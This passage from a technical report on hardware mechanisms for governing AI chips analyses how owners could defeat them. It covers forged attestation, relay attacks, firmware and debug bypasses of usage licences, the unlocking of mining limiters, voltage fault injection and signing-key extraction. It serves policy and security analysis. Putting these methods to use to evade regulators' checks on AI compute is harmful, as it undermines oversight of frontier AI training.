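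The interposer attacks probably don't work on the H100 itself, because its memory is inside the GPU package, leaving no slot to put a circuit board in. De Meulemeester and Wilke list close integration of memory as one of two fundamental remedies, though it limits how much memory a machine can have. The other is stronger encryption, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned.

The attack in *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) needs no hardware. The Reverse Map Table protects itself once it is running, but during setup the security processor had to protect it by blocking outside writes at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde found that the block didn't account for data already waiting in the CPU's caches, which could reach memory after the block ended. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, could use this to corrupt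 one entry and then the whole table. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server processors they tested, Zen 3, 4 and 5.

Besides forging attestation, Schlüter and Shinde switched on a virtual machine's debug mode after its user had attested it, which gave them access to all its memory. They needed at most 7.2 milliseconds for a 99.9% chance of success. The user's report had correctly stated that debug mode was off, but the user received no notice when that changed. A verifier who wants to know a chip's state over a month therefore can't rely on one good report at the start, and even frequent reports won't help if the attacker can forge them.

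AMD received a report of the flaw in February 2025 and disclosed it in October. Its severity score is 5.9, according to The Hacker News (2025), and MITRE's *CVE-2025-0033* (2025) lists the firmware versions that fix it.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a later, closely related attack. Malicious motherboard firmware diverted the security processor's writes, so the setup of the table never reached memory. This worked because the security processor didn't check that the motherboard firmware had locked the settings that route data around the chip. On a Zen 5 server, the attack forged the attestation report every time. On AMD's EPYC 9005 processors, version 1.0.0.6 of the platform firmware fixed RMPocalypse, and version 1.0.0.8 fixed Fabricked.

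AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also gives Fabricked a score of 5.9. These scores are lower because the attacker needs administrator rights on the server. The server's owner already has those rights, so published scores may be a poor way to rank bugs for chip regulation.

All four attacks depend on AMD keeping the hash in memory that other components can reach. The H100's measurement registers are inside the GPU, which should make this kind of substitution harder, though outsiders can't easily confirm it.

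The AMD bugs still matter for AI chips, because Nvidia's confidential computing needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Gu and colleagues tested their H100s in a server with AMD EPYC 9634 processors. These belong to the 9004 series, which Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists as affected by RMPocalypse. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

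The AMD bugs don't change what the GPU signs about its own firmware, so a regulator that sends the nonce and checks the signed report on its own computer can trust the report as much as before. But if the regulator relies on a verifier running in the owner's virtual machine, the owner can alter that verifier to approve anything. A training log kept by software in the virtual machine would be equally unreliable.

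### An accurate report from another machine

Suppose a company has one compliant GPU and a hundred modified ones. When a verifier sends a nonce to a server with a modified GPU, the server can forward it to the compliant GPU and return that GPU's answer. This is a *relay attack*. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent it, because the compliant GPU signs any nonce it receives. TEE.fail used a GPU report from another machine in this way.

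The trick works best if the verifier only asks for a genuine GPU in good condition, as a cloud customer might. A regulator with a register of chips can ask for chip X by its device identity, and only chip X can produce the answer. To account for a hundred registered chips, the owner would need a hundred working device identity keys. But the answer shows only that chip X exists and runs approved firmware, not that it is in the server the inspector is looking at or that it did the work in question.

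Timing can expose a relay between distant cities, but not one within a building. At a signal speed of 200 km per millisecond, forwarding a message to a GPU 100 metres away adds about one microsecond to the round trip, far too little to notice among ordinary network delays.

A cloud customer can instead tie the report to an encrypted connection. On the H100, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it all the keys that protect data passing between them. If the customer confirms that the GPU holding those keys is the one that signed the report, the operator can't have a different GPU decrypt the data. This check works only if the customer controls the software at the CPU end of the connection. An owner trying to deceive a regulator controls that software and can open a connection to the compliant GPU while the modified ones do the forbidden work.

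### A verifier that accepts too much

A verifier that doesn't use a fresh nonce will also accept a recording of an old report. A predictable nonce defeats location checks too, because the owner could collect the chip's signatures in advance and store them on a small computer near the landmark.

A verifier that skips the revocation check will accept reports signed with keys that the manufacturer has already declared untrustworthy. A verifier that attempts the check can make the same mistake if it accepts reports when the revocation service doesn't respond, because an owner who controls the network can block the request. Rejecting reports in that case is safer, but then an outage at the service could make every uncompromised chip fail verification.

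The verifier must also update its list of acceptable firmware as new vulnerabilities are found. For Fabricked, AMD published the minimum version value that an attestation report should contain once a machine has the fix. A verifier that doesn't raise its minimum will keep accepting unpatched machines. If the verifier does raise its minimum, an owner who refuses the update will fail the check, unless the bug also lets the owner forge the version value. AMD says it made the fix for a separate microcode flaw, found by Google researchers, visible in attestation for the same reason.

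The code that checks the evidence may be wrong. In CVE-2026-5818, Caliptra failed to reject the MCU's firmware when verifying it. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) describes a simpler mistake in the boot ROMs of four microcontrollers, none of them AI chips. The ROM didn't properly check that the numbers in a signature were within the valid range, so it could accept an invalid signature. A similar error in the SPDM software that a regulator uses to check reports could let an owner forge a report without any key.

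The regulator can repair its own software without the owner's help. If it has kept the old reports and the nonces it sent, it can also run the corrected checks on them to identify the reports it should have rejected.

### Which guarantees fall

| Failure | Identity | State | Location | Workload claims | Use limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware changes after the check (CVE-2026-11835) | Holds | Fails | Holds while the key can't leave the chip | Fail if the new firmware can alter the records | Fail if the new firmware controls them |
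| The genuine key signs a false measurement (BadRAM, Battering RAM, RMPocalypse, Fabricked) | Holds | Fails, for the virtual machine in these cases | Holds while the key can't leave the chip | Fail if they rely on the virtual machine | Fail if they rely on the virtual machine |
| The report comes from another machine | Holds only for the chip that answered | Holds only for the chip that answered | Holds only for the chip that answered | Fail | Hold |
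| The verifier accepts a bad report | Fails if it accepts a forged signature or a revoked key | Fails | Fails if the nonce is predictable or the signature is forged | Fail | Hold, unless licences depend on the report |

Malicious firmware can make a chip sign a false statement about its software, but the signature still comes from that chip, so it can often still prove the chip's identity. A regulator could tolerate many of these bugs when checking only whether a particular GPU is still in Malaysia, but very few when checking what the GPU has been computing.

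In the Caliptra case, whether a use limit survives depends on which processor enforces it. If the MCU's firmware enforces the licence, an attacker who has taken over the MCU can already ignore it without exploiting the ROM bug. Swapping Caliptra's firmware would then mainly help to hide the violation. If the licence is enforced by another processor that neither the MCU nor Caliptra controls, the limit could survive even though the chip's reports are false.

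That independence disappears if the regulator issues licences based on attestation. Suppose a server renews a chip's licence every month after receiving a report that lists approved firmware. An owner who can produce a false report will receive a genuine licence, signed with the regulator's authority key, and the chip will correctly accept it.

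## Which bugs let a chip run past its usage limits?

An owner who can't trick a regulator into issuing a licence can instead attack the chip's licence check, so that the chip keeps running with an expired licence or none. No AI chip on the market is known to enforce a government licence, so most of the evidence comes from commercial limits on graphics cards and cars, and from bugs in components that a licence check might depend on.

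### How a licence check works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a check that doesn't need a clock:

1. The chip generates a nonce and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its authority key.
3. The chip verifies the signature with a stored public key and confirms that the licence matches the nonce.
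4. The chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero every time the power comes on.
5. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

The chip has to keep renewing its permission to run because a regulator can't rely on sending it an order to stop. Petrie points out that the chip may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

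An unlicensed chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from the think tank RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, and compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that ties processor features to a licence. Nvidia already limits unlicensed GPUs that serve virtual machines. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, an unlicensed GPU starts at full speed, slows down after 20 minutes, and no longer runs general computation after 24 hours. Nvidia enforces this in software, and for some uses it relies on the contract alone. These measures are probably enough for customers who don't want a dispute with their supplier, but not for an owner determined to evade a rule.

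If the licence check runs in firmware, an attacker who gets around secure boot can load firmware that leaves it out. Caliptra's CVE-2026-11835, listed in OSV as a secure-boot bypass, might allow this on a chip that ran the check in Caliptra's firmware. Rolling the firmware back to an older signed version with a faulty check would have the same effect.

The chip might also accept a licence twice if its random number generator repeated a nonce, which would let the owner renew the allowance with an old licence. Petrie estimates that with a sound generator, the chance of a 128-bit nonce matching any previously licensed one is about 1 in 10^25, even after five years of licensing a million chips.

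Anyone who stole an authority key could sign unlimited licences for every chip that trusts it, even if the chips had no bugs. Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use the key, and would give different batches of chips different keys. The servers that issue licences also need protection, since an attacker who could fool one might not need the key. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24241* (2026) describes an authentication flaw in Nvidia's commercial licensing server, although the only consequence it lists is disclosure of information.

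### Debug access

Chips have debug features that let engineers inspect and control their internal circuits when diagnosing faults. Someone with enough debug access could presumably raise the usage allowance or skip the licence check. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that some security states deliberately give an outside operator "full invasive capabilities". According to its *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the factory closes debug access on a Caliptra chip after initial testing and reopens it while writing the chip's secret seed into its fuses. Unlocking a chip that is already in production use requires a signed token.

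CVE-2026-11836 is a bug in how Caliptra checks that token. A token should unlock one particular device, but Caliptra didn't confirm which device the token was for, so a valid token for one device could unlock another that trusts the same unlock key (NVD, *CVE-2026-11836*, 2026). The bug affects ROM versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 and 2.1.0 to 2.1.1, and firmware versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0.

The Caliptra project gave this bug a severity score of only 1.8 out of 10. An attacker needs access to the service that signs tokens for the chip's maker, and can unlock only chips that already share the same unlock authority. A 384-bit nonce still prevents anyone from reusing an old token.

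A chip regulator might take this bug more seriously. If the manufacturer issued a token to unlock one faulty chip, the bug might let the owner use it on a working chip instead, while the manufacturer's records showed only the faulty one. But each additional chip would need its own token, so unlocking 10,000 chips would take 10,000 requests, which the manufacturer ought to notice.

Some cloud companies design AI chips and run them in their own data centres, so they could hold the unlock key and issue a token for any of their chips, whether or not the chip has the bug. A regulator would have to keep the key from the owner or detect when a chip had been unlocked. On a Caliptra chip, unlocking changes the keys, and attestation should reveal that change, but attestation wouldn't stop the chip from computing.

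Nvidia has had debug problems in systems already in wide use. Vulners' *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists a security bulletin that Nvidia published on 2 September 2025, "NVIDIA HGX and DGX VBIOS and LS10", for its multi-GPU HGX boards and DGX servers. A misconfiguration of the VBIOS could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level. The flaw affects all versions up to 1.7.1 on Hopper systems and up to 1.2.0 on Blackwell systems, according to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), which reproduces the details Nvidia submitted. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302* (2025) describes the same weakness in LS10, another component of these systems.

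It is unclear whether CVE-2025-23301 would let an attacker get past a usage limit, because the published descriptions don't say which parts of the chip the unsafe level exposes. An attacker could get past the limit if the bug let them write to the circuits that hold the allowance, but just crashing the GPU wouldn't help. Nvidia mentions only denial of service as a possible result, and the bug's severity score of 4.2 assumes minor damage to integrity and none to confidentiality.

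A related weakness appeared in May 2026 in a controller in Nvidia's newer B300 systems. Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) again lists denial of service as the result, but its severity rating assumes serious damage to integrity.

### When the checker crashes

A bug that only crashes the security core can still matter for a use limit. CVE-2026-7328 affects version 2.1.0 of the firmware that Caliptra runs after booting. Someone with privileges on the machine can put Caliptra into an error state by sending a command containing a memory address that the firmware fails to check, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7328*. The attacker doesn't learn any secrets or change any firmware, but OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) lists a severity score of 6.8, more than a point higher than the secure-boot bypass. Scoring the crash higher makes some sense for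 a cloud company that needs its servers to stay up.

OSV describes the impact beyond availability as "integration-specific", meaning it depends on how the chip's designer connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip. Suppose Caliptra enforces a licence. If the rest of the chip computes until Caliptra sends a stop signal, a crash removes the limit (it *fails open*). If the rest of the chip computes only while Caliptra keeps sending a signal to continue, a crash stops the chip (the limit *fails closed*).

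Under Nvidia's commercial licensing, an unlicensed GPU runs at full speed for 20 minutes. A regulator could allow a similar grace period, but the chip would have to store how much of it the owner had used, or a restart might renew it. Petrie's design avoids this problem by starting the chip with a usage allowance of zero.

Failing closed is the obvious choice for a regulator, but it puts honest owners at risk. An intruder could use a crash bug to shut down a whole data centre. A network failure would eventually shut it down too, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. If someone destroyed every copy of the authority key, the chips would stop permanently.

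Ma and Forzani (2026) argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that shutting a chip down completely disrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They propose slowing the chip instead, by restricting its memory system. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models, which first process the prompt (*prefill*) and then generate the answer (*decode*). Cutting the L2 cache, a memory shared by the whole GPU, to one-eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by up to 80% but hardly affected decode. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode speed by 80% but hardly affected prefill. A regulator would therefore need both controls to slow both phases. The simulations did not cover training.

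At one-fifth of normal speed, five chips can do roughly the work of one, so a determined owner might buy more. RAND's 1% is much stricter. Ma and Forzani's throttle also takes effect only when it receives a signal, and they acknowledge that an adversary may try to block it. If someone blocked it, the chip would keep running at full speed. It would be safer to make the slow mode the default and have a valid licence lift it. Both versions depend on Ma and Forzani's assumption that nobody can alter the hardware inside the chip.

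### Work that avoids the limit

An owner may also be able to avoid a partial limit by using parts of the chip that the limit doesn't cover. In 2021 Nvidia began selling the CMP 170HX, a card for cryptocurrency mining with the same core architecture as the A100 but deliberately reduced performance for general computing. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tested software that avoided the slowed operations without disabling the limit. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic ran more than 15 times as fast as before, and some language models ran more than three times as fast. One of Xing's aims was to ease the shortage of computing power that US export controls have caused in places such as mainland China.

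Limits on communication between chips could have the same weakness. One proposal would cap communication at 1 GB per second outside an authorised group of chips, so that nobody could link thousands of chips to train a frontier model. An owner might respond by using training methods that need less communication. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published an analysis of which cap would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

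Nvidia designed its cryptocurrency-mining limiter to restrict one kind of work on otherwise unrestricted chips. The RTX 3060, a gaming card released in February 2021, halved its own speed when mining Ethereum. Nvidia hoped that miners would then leave some cards for gamers. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes the company's claim that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented owners from removing the limiter.

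The following month, Nvidia itself published a driver for developers that lacked the complete limiter code, and the cards accepted it because it had a genuine Nvidia signature (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Notebookcheck reported that the driver raised mining speed from 25 million to between 45 and 50 million hashes per second. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and it had no expiry date. The damage was partial because the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of its other mining checks still worked.

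The company that held the signing key had signed a driver containing code meant for internal development, so the bypass required neither a cryptographic flaw nor a stolen key. AI chips with use limits would carry the same risk, because their makers would presumably need unrestricted firmware for testing, and a signed copy could leak.

Nvidia then updated the limiter and added it to most other cards of that generation. By August 2021 mining software could reach about 70% of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash removed the limit completely on all but two of the affected models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. On one model, the RTX 3080 Ti, this raised mining speed from 85–88 million hashes per second to 117 million (PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). Later that month NiceHash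 got the remaining two models to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The limiter had lasted about 15 months, and the financial reward for defeating it was fairly small. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day.

According to PC Gamer, miners could already get full use out of a card by mining two cryptocurrencies at once. A limiter that has to recognise forbidden work gives the owner a reason to disguise that work or mix it with something else. An AI rule that banned only large training runs would have the same problem, but a licence covering all of a chip's computation avoids it because it doesn't depend on identifying the work.

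### The Tesla seat heaters

An attacker can also use fault injection to make a chip skip a check. The best-documented case of someone unlocking paid features this way involves Tesla cars. Some Teslas have hardware, such as heated rear seats, that works only after the customer pays. The infotainment computer runs on an AMD processor, and its secure boot starts in the AMD Secure Processor, the same kind of root of trust that AMD uses in its server CPUs.

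That processor's boot ROM checks a public key against a stored hash, as Caliptra's does. The check depends on the processor carrying out the comparison correctly. In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) briefly lowered the supply voltage, which made the processor accept a key it should have rejected. The attack required physical access to the car's computer and some electronics that looked inexpensive. It gave the researchers full control of the infotainment system, and they switched on the rear seat heaters without paying. They also extracted the credentials that identify the car to Tesla.

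The researchers told AMD in 2021 that the processor was susceptible to this kind of attack. A software update can't fix the weakness. When they informed Tesla in 2023, the company was "relieved" that the effect of a single fault didn't last. An attacker has to repeat the fault every time the infotainment system boots. But a separate controller called the Gateway stores the car's settings, which survive a restart, so one successful fault was enough to keep the seat heating enabled.

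The Gateway also provided the best defence. It changes protected settings only if the request has a valid signature, and Tesla told the researchers that the seat heaters had become one of these settings in software release 2022.44. After that, an attacker with full control of the infotainment system would have needed another vulnerability in the Gateway to unlock the heaters. TechRadar's *An unpatchable AMD chip flaw is jailbreaking Tesla cars* reports the researchers' statement that the attack couldn't unlock every paid upgrade.

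It would make sense to build an AI chip's usage limit in a similar way, enforcing it on a different processor from the one an attacker is most likely to take over. The chip should also not store the result of a licence check permanently, because one successful fault could then unlock it for good. Petrie's allowance meets this condition because it disappears when the power goes off.

### Petrie's thousands of off-switches

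Petrie previously proposed a licence check in firmware, using security hardware that chips already have. It would be quick to deploy, but it would have a single point of failure that a skilled attacker could target. The 2025 design instead puts thousands of separate checks on the chip, but Petrie reports no prototype.

Each check is in a *security block*, a small circuit with its own random number generator, licence verifier and usage allowance. The block also performs a simple task the chip needs, such as part of an addition or sending data left or right. If its allowance runs out, the block stops doing that task and the chip's results become wrong. An ordinary processor on the chip can carry nonces and licences to and from the blocks, because their security doesn't depend on anything outside them.

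The blocks would be small. Petrie cites a signature verifier with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. If each whole block took 40,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block would have the authority's public key built into its circuits and would store no secret key.

In Petrie's threat analysis, the main adversary is a secret, non-governmental project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie also considers a harder case, in which a government attacks the chips openly. The table shows the main attacks and defences from the analysis. The last column is an inference about whether having thousands of blocks helps.

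| Attack | Petrie's main defences | Does the number of blocks help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse a licence | Random nonces, or a counter in permanent memory | No, if all the blocks generate nonces in the same flawed way |
| Use only circuits that no block controls | Audit the layout so that every path passes through several blocks | Yes, if the audit is correct |
| Make the chip skip checks with voltage or laser faults | Random timing; circuits that detect faults | Yes |
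| Edit the circuits physically | Put the security circuits right next to essential ones | Yes |
| Extract secrets from the chip | Store none | There is nothing to extract |
| Add a backdoor during design or manufacture | Audit the design; take apart and photograph a sample of chips | No, if the backdoor is in the shared design |
| Break the signature algorithm | Use several algorithms | Only if the blocks use different ones |
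| Steal the authority key | Require several parties to use it; give each batch its own key | No |

Defenders usually have to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that this design reverses the situation, because the attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip. (Elsewhere the requirement is "the majority" of the blocks. The true number would depend on how much work the owner could route around the blocks that still functioned.)

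The argument is strong when an attacker targets blocks individually. If a fault gets past any one block with probability p, the blocks fail independently, and the attacker must defeat all n of them, the chance of success is p^n. Even if p is 90%, the chance of getting past 1,000 blocks in one attempt is 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 10^46. But the blocks share a power supply, so a single voltage drop could affect many of them at once. Petrie therefore proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times.

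The calculation changes if all the blocks have the same design. Let q be the probability that the design contains a flaw that the attacker can find and use on every block. Then:

chance of unlocking the chip = q + (1 − q) × p^n

Adding blocks shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change q. If q is 1%, the chance of failure is at least 1%, however many blocks the chip has. The attacker still has to defeat every block, but could use the same trick on each one, and software could repeat the trick on every chip of the same model.

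One such flaw was the signature-checking error in Espressif's microcontrollers. It was in code for ECDSA, the same signature algorithm that Petrie chose for the main design. If every block had a similar error, a program could forge a licence for each nonce despite the random timing and tiny circuits. The blocks are also fixed in silicon, so the maker couldn't correct them in chips it had already sold.

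Petrie anticipates this problem and suggests combining several kinds of block on each chip:

- Some blocks could use a counter instead of random nonces. A daily licence for five years would need about 2,000 bits of permanent memory. However, the counter needs a high-voltage supply to record each licence, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable it.
- Others could replace public-key signatures with a secret key shared between the block and the authority. This protects against a break in public-key cryptography but puts a secret back on the chip.
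- A third kind could use no cryptography at all. The block and the authority would share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would reveal 50 bits that the block had chosen at random. After about five years, an attacker who had recorded all the licences would know up to half of the secret. They would typically have to guess the other 25 bits of a new licence, which allows 2^25 combinations, or about a year of guessing at one per second.

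Combining different designs would help a great deal if their flaws were independent. If each of three designs had a 1% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that all three had one would be one in a million. That figure applies only if the chip is useless without approval from all three kinds of block. If one kind guards only part of the chip, an attacker who defeats the other two might still have enough working circuits to use the chip.

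The flaws might not be independent either. The same engineers could make the same mistake in all three designs, or reuse one faulty allowance counter. An audit could also miss a path that bypasses every kind of block. Formal verification might reduce these risks, since a 40,000-transistor circuit is small enough that proving its logic correct seems realistic. The physical weaknesses would remain, and having thousands of blocks helps most against those.

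If a chip combines designs and needs approval from all three kinds of block, a bug that makes any one of them reject valid licences will stop the chip, even for an honest owner. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to keep the risk down.

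## What does an attacker gain from a chip's extracted private key?

An attacker who copies a chip's private key can sign false statements on any computer for as long as verifiers accept the key. Verifiers can't distinguish these signatures from the chip's own. Taking over the chip's firmware also lets an attacker make the chip sign false statements, but only while they control the chip. The harm from a copied key depends mostly on which key it is.

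### From one firmware version to every chip

The attestation key has the narrowest use of these keys. An attacker who extracts it can sign a report listing any measurements they choose, and they know which ones to list because Nvidia publishes the reference values.

A stolen key should affect only one chip running one firmware version, but if the certificate doesn't record which firmware the key belongs to, the thief can use an old key to sign a report that lists new firmware. AMD's server CPUs avoid this problem. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) explains that anyone requesting a certificate from AMD's key server has to specify both the chip and its firmware version numbers. A verifier can then refuse keys that belong to a flawed version.

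The device identity key is more useful to an attacker than an attestation key because it certifies attestation keys. An attacker who steals it can create a new attestation key on a laptop, sign a certificate for that key, and claim the chip is running any firmware version, including ones released after the theft.

Either key can be useful beyond the chip it came from if the verifier accepts any genuine chip. Buhren and Krachenfels describe an attacker who extracts a key from one AMD CPU in private and uses it to fake reports about a server the attacker has never touched. A regulator can prevent this by asking for a report from a specific chip.

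If many chips share a key, extracting it from one chip compromises them all. Authority keys also cover many chips, but they aren't stored on the chips, so nobody can extract one by attacking a chip. They are usually layered. For its network switches, NVIDIA has a root key, an intermediate key held at its headquarters, and further keys, held at the manufacturing facilities, that certify individual devices. Someone who stole one facility's key could create valid identities for switches that don't exist.

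| Stolen secret | What the thief can do | Does a firmware update stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Sign false reports for one chip and one firmware version | Yes, if the verifier then rejects the old version |
| Device identity key | Certify new attestation keys and report any firmware for that chip | No |
| The secret that the boot ROM starts from | Calculate that chip's derived keys for any firmware | No |
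| Key shared by many chips | Do whatever the key allows, for every chip that shares it | Not if the key is fixed in hardware |
| Authority key that certifies devices | Create identities for chips that don't exist | No |

### How far a leak spreads through the layers

Under DICE, each firmware stage's secret depends on the previous stage's secret and on the stage's own code. Suppose a bug exposes the runtime stage's secret and the manufacturer releases corrected runtime firmware. The new firmware has a different hash, so the chip derives a new secret for it from the previous stage's secret. The attacker doesn't have the previous stage's secret and can't calculate the new one.

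If the bug is in the first stage, fixing only the runtime firmware doesn't help. The attacker knows the first stage's secret and can hash the new runtime firmware, so they can calculate the new runtime secret. The manufacturer has to change the first stage. If the leak comes from the boot ROM, the attacker has the secret at the start of the chain and can calculate every later one. The manufacturer can't change the boot ROM or the fused secret, so no update can fix this.

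AMD's CPUs show this in practice, although their scheme differs from DICE. It uses version numbers instead of hashes of the code. For a single firmware component with version number v, it works roughly like this:

secret(v) = secret(255) hashed 255 − v times

Version 7's secret is therefore 248 hashes from the start, and version 6's is 249. Firmware at version 7 can hash its own secret once more to get version 6's, which lets a server present itself as an older version for compatibility. It can't get version 8's secret, because that would require reversing a hash. The full scheme repeats this process for each component that has a version number.

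The boot ROM begins with the secret for version 255. Buhren and Krachenfels made it accept their own firmware, labelled with the highest possible version number, and the ROM passed that firmware the secrets from the top of the chain. They could then calculate a valid signing key for every possible combination of firmware versions on that chip. AMD had introduced the scheme because its earlier CPUs each had one permanent signing key that nobody could revoke. The scheme limits the damage from bugs in firmware that runs after the boot ROM, but it couldn't protect against an attack on the boot ROM itself.

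### What extraction has cost on AMD chips

A brief drop in voltage can make AMD's boot ROM accept the wrong public key. In the 2021 attack, Buhren and Krachenfels successfully exploited this weakness on three generations of AMD server CPUs, Zen 1, 2 and 3. The same weakness was later used to unlock Tesla's seat heaters.

The attack mainly required a microcontroller costing about $30 and a $12 device for reprogramming flash memory. Preparing the Zen 3 server took the researchers less than four hours. The attack then ran automatically, restarting the machine about every three seconds until a fault had the right effect. Only one attempt in several hundred worked, but the average wait was 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. To prove that they had the keys, the researchers signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone could check against public keys from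 AMD's server. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) later applied the attack to AMD's consumer processors. They targeted the firmware TPM, a program on AMD's security processor that stores secrets such as disk-encryption keys. The TPM encrypts its data with keys derived from a secret unique to each chip. The researchers extracted enough information from three Ryzen processors, one in a laptop, to derive those keys, and decrypted a disk protected by Microsoft's BitLocker in its default TPM-only mode.

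The equipment cost about $195, most of it for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. A practiced attacker needed two to three hours for each new device. Once the attacker had a chip's secret, they could return and decrypt its current data in about 15 minutes, without causing another fault.

On older AMD chips, an oversight in the encryption hardware let Jacob and colleagues recover the secret one byte at a time. AMD blocked that method on Zen 3 processors, but firmware still had to be able to use the secret. The attackers had the chip perform the first step of the key calculation, copied the result, and did the remaining steps themselves. Hiding a secret may achieve very little if an attacker controls the firmware that uses it.

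All of this evidence comes from CPUs. It also shows why an attacker who can already control the chip with a voltage fault might still want its key. That control ends when the chip restarts, but a copied key remains useful after the attacker has disconnected the equipment and put the chip back in service.

### TEE.fail

Attackers can also take a key without causing any fault, by watching a chip use it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that does this to Intel and AMD server CPUs. A TEE, or *trusted execution environment*, is a protected area in which these CPUs run programs that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to read or alter. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

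Like Battering RAM, the attack uses an interposer, but this one only records the traffic between the CPU and its memory. The CPU encrypts data before sending it to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This lets an eavesdropper recognise when a value appears there again, even without being able to read it.

That is enough to expose a signing key. Intel's CPUs sign with ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. To make a signature, the CPU picks a secret number k, which it uses only once, and calculates

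s = (z + r × d) ÷ k

where d is the private key, z is the hash of the message, and r is a number calculated from k. (The arithmetic is modular, meaning that it wraps around at a fixed large number.) The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

d = (s × k − z) ÷ r

Anyone who has the message and its signature knows everything else on the right-hand side, so the CPU must keep k secret. To calculate r faster, the CPU first precomputes a table of values. It then works through k a few bits at a time, and those bits determine which entry it reads next. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted entries as the CPU filled the table. When the CPU later read an entry, they matched it to their recording to learn the corresponding bits of k, and they recovered the key from a single signature.

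Earlier work estimated that equipment for watching a server's memory cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser (a device that records digital signals). Schneier describes theirs as a three-minute attack. It also requires control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has.

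Some of the same researchers had published a predecessor, WireTap, a few weeks earlier. WireTap also used an interposer to build a dictionary of encrypted values, but it worked only with older DDR4 memory, on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the new version extends the method to DDR5 memory and the fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors. Intel continued to regard such physical attacks as out of scope.

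Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from Intel CPUs. Each such key belongs to one CPU and certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, which is much the same job as a device identity key does. With it, they certified their own attestation keys and signed whatever SGX or TDX reports they wanted, with no protection running. The servers were rated "UpToDate", Intel's highest status, so the owner of a fully patched machine could carry out the attack.

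The result on AMD was narrower. Zen 5 server CPUs have a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the software managing it, but not the signals travelling to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues used those signals to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The keys belonged to the software, not AMD, so they couldn't be used to forge AMD's attestation reports. But if a regulator's logging program signed its records inside such a virtual machine, the owner might be able to copy the program's key and write false records.

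Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' data private. All of Secret's validators (the computers that run the network) used the same master key. The researchers extracted a private key from the protected program on one validator and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed private data across the network.

The result most relevant to AI chips involved Nvidia's confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines, sometimes with a GPU. A user of an application that uses a GPU expects one report showing that the CPU is running an approved virtual machine and another showing that the GPU is genuine and protected. The researchers forged the CPU report with the stolen Intel key. For the GPU, they presented a real report from a different computer, and nothing in the evidence tied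 that GPU to the machine running the workload. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without protection.

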